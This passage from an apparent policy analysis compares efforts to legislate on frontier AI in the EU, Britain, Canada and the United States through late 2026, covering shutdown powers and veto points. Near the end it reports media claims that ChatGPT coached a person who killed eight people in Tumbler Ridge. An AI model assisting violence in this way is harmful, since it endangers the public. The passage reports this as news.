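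Lawmakers still disagree over which committee should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues cite a report that incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen supported a joint committee on AI, but on 1 December he lost the leadership election to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't taken a position on the idea. A special panel might not speed up legislation, because House select committees usually can't send bills to the floor, so the existing chairs would keep their power to stop them.

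Democrats gained full control of six more state governments and won attorney general offices in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. They will hold a majority of governorships for the first time since 2011. More states could now copy the laws in California, New York or Illinois, and the new attorneys general could defend state laws against the federal government. But several of the winning candidates campaigned on data centers, so their legislatures may spend the 2027 session on electricity prices and construction permits.

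The president's veto is the largest remaining obstacle to a strict federal law, and abolishing the filibuster wouldn't remove it. Trump can't run again, so an approaching election gives him less reason to follow public opinion than it gave the presidents in Canes-Wrone and Shotts's study who could seek re-election. Republican senators have more reason to follow it than he does, particularly those whose seats are up in 2028.

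Members of Congress may also respond to the last election. In *Mandate Politics* (2006), Grossback, Peterson and Stimson studied Congress after the elections of 1964, 1980 and 1994, which politicians and the press had interpreted as a message from voters. Members of both parties shifted their votes toward the supposed message, then drifted back within months. If politicians interpret the 2026 elections as a message about AI, Republican senators would be most open to a safety bill in the first half of 2027, when committees may still be disputing which of them should write it.

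## Comparison with the European Union, the United Kingdom and Canada

The filibuster and the two-year Congress can't explain what happens to AI bills outside the United States. The European Union has a law on frontier models that is stricter in several ways than any American one, even though many governments had to agree to it. Britain's government can pass almost any law it wants but has not passed one on frontier models. Canada's government introduced an AI bill, but the parliamentary session ended before it passed.

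### How the EU settled its rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by how risky their use was and had no separate rules for "general-purpose" models, which have many uses. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, halfway through the process. During the negotiations, the Council (where national governments vote) and the European Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

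In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for foundation models in the EU's AI Act and proposed codes of conduct instead. Mistral, a promising French developer, and Germany's Aleph Alpha had both lobbied against strict rules. To block the act in the Council, at least four countries with more than 35% of the EU's population had to oppose it. These three had about 47%, so they needed only one more country.

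Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023, after more than 35 hours of talks over three days. Parliament had set out its position in June, and comparing it with the final act shows what it gave up:

| Subject | Parliament's position | Final act |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | Every developer of a foundation model must identify and reduce its risks | Only developers of the most capable models must do this; the rest mainly have documentation and copyright duties |
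| Live facial recognition in public places | Complete ban | Ban, but police can use it for purposes such as finding abducted people or preventing a terrorist attack |
| Emotion recognition | Ban at work, in schools, in policing and at borders | Ban at work and in schools |
| Predictive policing | Broad ban | Ban on predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits |

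Several strict bans remained, including those on social scoring, harmful manipulation and scraping images of faces from the internet to build recognition databases, but none of them prohibits frontier models.

The rules for the most capable models are still strict by American standards. The act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Its developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine it up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €50 billion in revenue could be fined up to €1.5 billion. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

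The approaching European elections put more pressure on Parliament than on the governments of France, Germany and Italy. The elections were due in June 2024, Parliament's last session before them was in April, and lawyers needed weeks to finalize the text in every official language. A new Parliament could have resumed the work, but with different members and after months of delay. Parliament's negotiators wanted a law, while the three governments were willing to go without the chapter on models, which may be why Parliament made so many concessions. All 27 governments accepted the text in February 2024, and the Council gave final approval on 21 May, about two weeks before voting began.

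The election mattered here as a deadline. There is little sign that negotiators expected voters to reward or punish them over AI.

### A delay six days before the deadline

The act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here* (2026) explains that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. Lawmakers fast-tracked the delay because industry and national governments doubted that companies and regulators would be ready, and the Council approved it on 29 June (Pala, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*, 2026). It took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

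| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | No change |
| Bans on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

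The EU took more than three years to pass the AI Act and about eight months to delay part of it. As in Colorado, the companies that wanted a delay had to get a new law passed before that part took effect. They succeeded partly because even supporters of the rules could see that the standards were missing.

One of the postponed duties resembles the off switch that American pollsters ask about. It requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to stop it with a "stop" button or something similar. But this duty covers uses such as hiring and credit, so the delay did little to change the rules for frontier models.

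The Omnibus also made some rules stricter. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) cites the two new bans and stronger powers for the Commission's AI Office, which can carry out inspections and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The Commission had wanted to drop companies' duty to ensure their staff understand AI, but Parliament and the Council kept a softer version, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

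The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the act overregulates high-risk systems. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU mainly gave itself more time. If the standards are ready by late 2027 and companies still ask for another delay, the missing standards were probably not their main objection.

### Britain's missing bill

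The Labour Party won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons in July 2024 on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". A British government with a majority that size controls the Commons timetable and rarely loses a vote. The House of Lords can usually delay a bill for only about a year, and by convention it doesn't block manifesto promises.

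Polls gave ministers no reason to hold back:

| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute, 3,513 adults, late 2024 | What would make people more comfortable with AI | 72% chose laws and regulation |
| Same survey | Whether it is important that the government or regulators can stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm to the public | 88% said yes |
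| YouGov for Control AI, 2,344 adults, January 2025 | Whether developers should have to prove that their systems are safe before release | 87% in favor |
| Same survey | Whether to ban the development of AI smarter than humans | 60% in favor |

Control AI campaigns against superintelligence, and its questions don't mention drawbacks. The 88% result is more useful because it concerns a government's power to stop AI, which American pollsters have barely asked about. But it probably overstates support for such a power over frontier models, because respondents only had to call the power important and some may have been thinking of an ordinary product recall.

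The government kept promising a bill, and later postponing it:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | The King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans, repeats the promise of rules for the most powerful models |
| November 2024 | The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, says that a law will come within the next year |
| February 2025 | *The Guardian* reports that ministers have delayed the bill until at least the summer |
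| June 2025 | *The Guardian* reports a further delay of at least a year, in favor of a broader bill that would also cover copyright |
| July 2026 | Andy Burnham replaces Keir Starmer as prime minister, still without a bill |
| September 2026 | The government rejects an emergency shutdown power |
| 18 November 2026 | A Commons committee calls for an AI safety bill in the next session |
| 30 November 2026 | Burnham calls for an international agreement |

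*AI safety* (Rough, 2026), an October briefing for members of Parliament, confirmed that the government had introduced no legislation to keep its promise on powerful models. A 2026 crime law gave ministers the power to make AI safety regulations, mainly on illegal AI-generated content, but they hadn't yet used it.

### The reasons ministers gave

Ministers defended the 2025 delay by arguing that one comprehensive bill would be better than a narrow one. Labour Party sources told *The Guardian* that the government delayed because it didn't want to drive away AI companies or fall out with the Trump administration. The comprehensive bill didn't appear either, so scope is unlikely to have been the main problem.

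Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed adding the emergency shutdown power to a cybersecurity bill. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) quotes the government's answer that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models there wouldn't stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. That is a reasonable objection to a shutdown power, since most frontier developers are American or Chinese. It is a much weaker objection to incident reporting or safety tests, which Britain could require of any company that sells there, as the EU does. But Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so a company might withhold its best models rather than comply.

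The government also weakened its own argument on 19 October, when it proposed an amendment to the same cybersecurity bill. The amendment would help it find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent more of them, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reports that the clause would let the government inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. If ministers thought they could inspect foreign companies, their location was not a good reason for having no frontier law.

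The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised that month to legislate wherever necessary. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, replied that he had given no timetable and proposed no duty on developers (Woollacott, 2026, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

Members of Burnham's party wanted more. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found ten gaps in Britain's AI safety rules, including the lack of any power to halt deployment. Seven of the committee's eleven members are Labour. The committee asked for a regulator that could pause high-risk training, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. But select committees can only make recommendations, which ministers can ignore. Alex Sobel, another Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, but private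 member's bills rarely become law without government support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

The simplest explanation is that AI safety wasn't a priority for the people in charge. *The Financial Times*, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, described AI as "largely peripheral" for Burnham when he took office. He told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that he'd had to be persuaded to put an AI minister in the Cabinet (LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*). By then, a cyberattack that probably used AI tools had forced a government department to take services offline. The AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, had also warned him that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it.

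Burnham said it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in importance as an issue since July, according to *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times). He responded by creating a Cabinet committee on AI and seeking an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027. Khan (2026), in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*, objected that principles are not laws and that the government had refused only weeks earlier to commit to an AI bill or a regulator.

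An international agreement would solve more of the problem than a British law could, because it could cover American and Chinese developers. But it would also need the consent of other governments, including one whose president opposes strict AI rules. In effect, Burnham moved the question from British lawmaking, which has very few veto points, to international negotiation, which has many.

### Canada's bill and the end of a session

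Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, as part of a larger bill on privacy. The act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, and left most details, including which systems counted, to later regulations. It also included a kind of shutdown mandate, under which a minister could have ordered a company to stop using a system that created a serious risk of imminent harm.

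On 6 January 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and had Parliament prorogued, which ends a session and kills the government bills still before it. The AI bill died after almost 31 months without a final vote in the House of Commons. A government can ask the Commons to revive a bill after prorogation, but the April election would have killed this one anyway.

The calendar was only the immediate cause of the bill's failure. The government had no majority, critics complained that it had written the bill with too little consultation, and the committee studying it had been stuck for months, partly over the privacy sections. Putting the AI rules in the same bill as privacy law had exposed them to disputes unrelated to AI, as later happened in Massachusetts with disputes over housing and taxes.

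The next government's actions are better evidence. Trudeau's party won the election under Mark Carney and could have reintroduced the bill. Instead, the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, said in June 2025 that Canada would move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". The bill might have passed if the session had lasted another six months, but after it died, its supporters no longer had a government that wanted it.

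Canada has since moved towards narrower rules. Bill C-34, which the government introduced on 10 June 2026, would make chatbot companies reduce the risk of harmful content and have a plan for users in crisis. A proposed regulator could issue binding orders and impose penalties of up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue (BetaKit, *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"*). Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, who leads a Canadian AI safety group, called the bill a good first step whose effect would depend on the details (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*).

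In September, media reports suggested that ChatGPT had coached the person who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, that February. Carney then promised that Parliament would deal with AI safety in the autumn, though CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) noted that he might have meant C-34, which was not yet law. Solomon sought international cooperation on testing frontier models. Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* quotes him saying that safe AI "will require global regulation".

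### Which explanations hold up

| Government | Veto points | Main source of delay or weakening | Frontier law by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Many | France, Germany and Italy | Yes |
| United Kingdom | Few | The government itself | No |
| Canada | Few, but no majority for the government that proposed the bill | A stalled committee, prorogation, then a new government with other priorities | No |
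| United States (federal) | Many | Committees, one senator's objection, disputes over state laws | No |

Veto points alone can't explain inaction, because the EU has many and still passed the AI Act, while Britain has few and has passed no comparable law. In veto-point theory, having few veto points makes it possible for a government to act but doesn't mean it will. Abolishing the filibuster might therefore make a strict American law possible without making it likely.

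Britain is also evidence against the idea that high poll support is enough to pass AI legislation. Its voters favored regulation by margins similar to those in the United States, and a governing party had promised it.

The comparison strengthens explanations based on what leaders want and how much the issue matters to them, as the examples of Newsom and Hochul had in the states. Resistance from companies looks important outside the United States too, since France and Germany fought the EU's model rules when they had their own companies to protect. All three governments acted or proposed to act on familiar harms such as sexual images, illegal content or dangerous chatbots, much as American states passed strict rules to protect children, so that pattern evidently doesn't depend on American institutions.

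Deadlines have no consistent effect. One helped produce the EU's act, another ended Canada's bill, and a third pushed the EU into a delay.

These three cases can't show whether public opinion affects the passage of AI safety legislation because the governments differ in too many ways. The EU has a larger market than Britain or Canada, so companies are less likely to leave it, and most of the companies affected by its rules on AI models are foreign. The pollsters also asked different questions, so nobody can compare support for the same bill across countries.

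The cases aren't independent either. Between February and November 2025, Britain delayed its AI legislation for the first time, Canada elected a government less interested in regulation, the US House voted to block state AI laws, and the EU proposed postponing its high-risk duties. Fear of falling behind economically, or pressure from Washington, may have affected all of these decisions. The EU may have a frontier law mainly because it finished negotiating before then. If its talks had started two years later, it might have adopted something much closer to the codes of conduct that France, Germany and Italy wanted.
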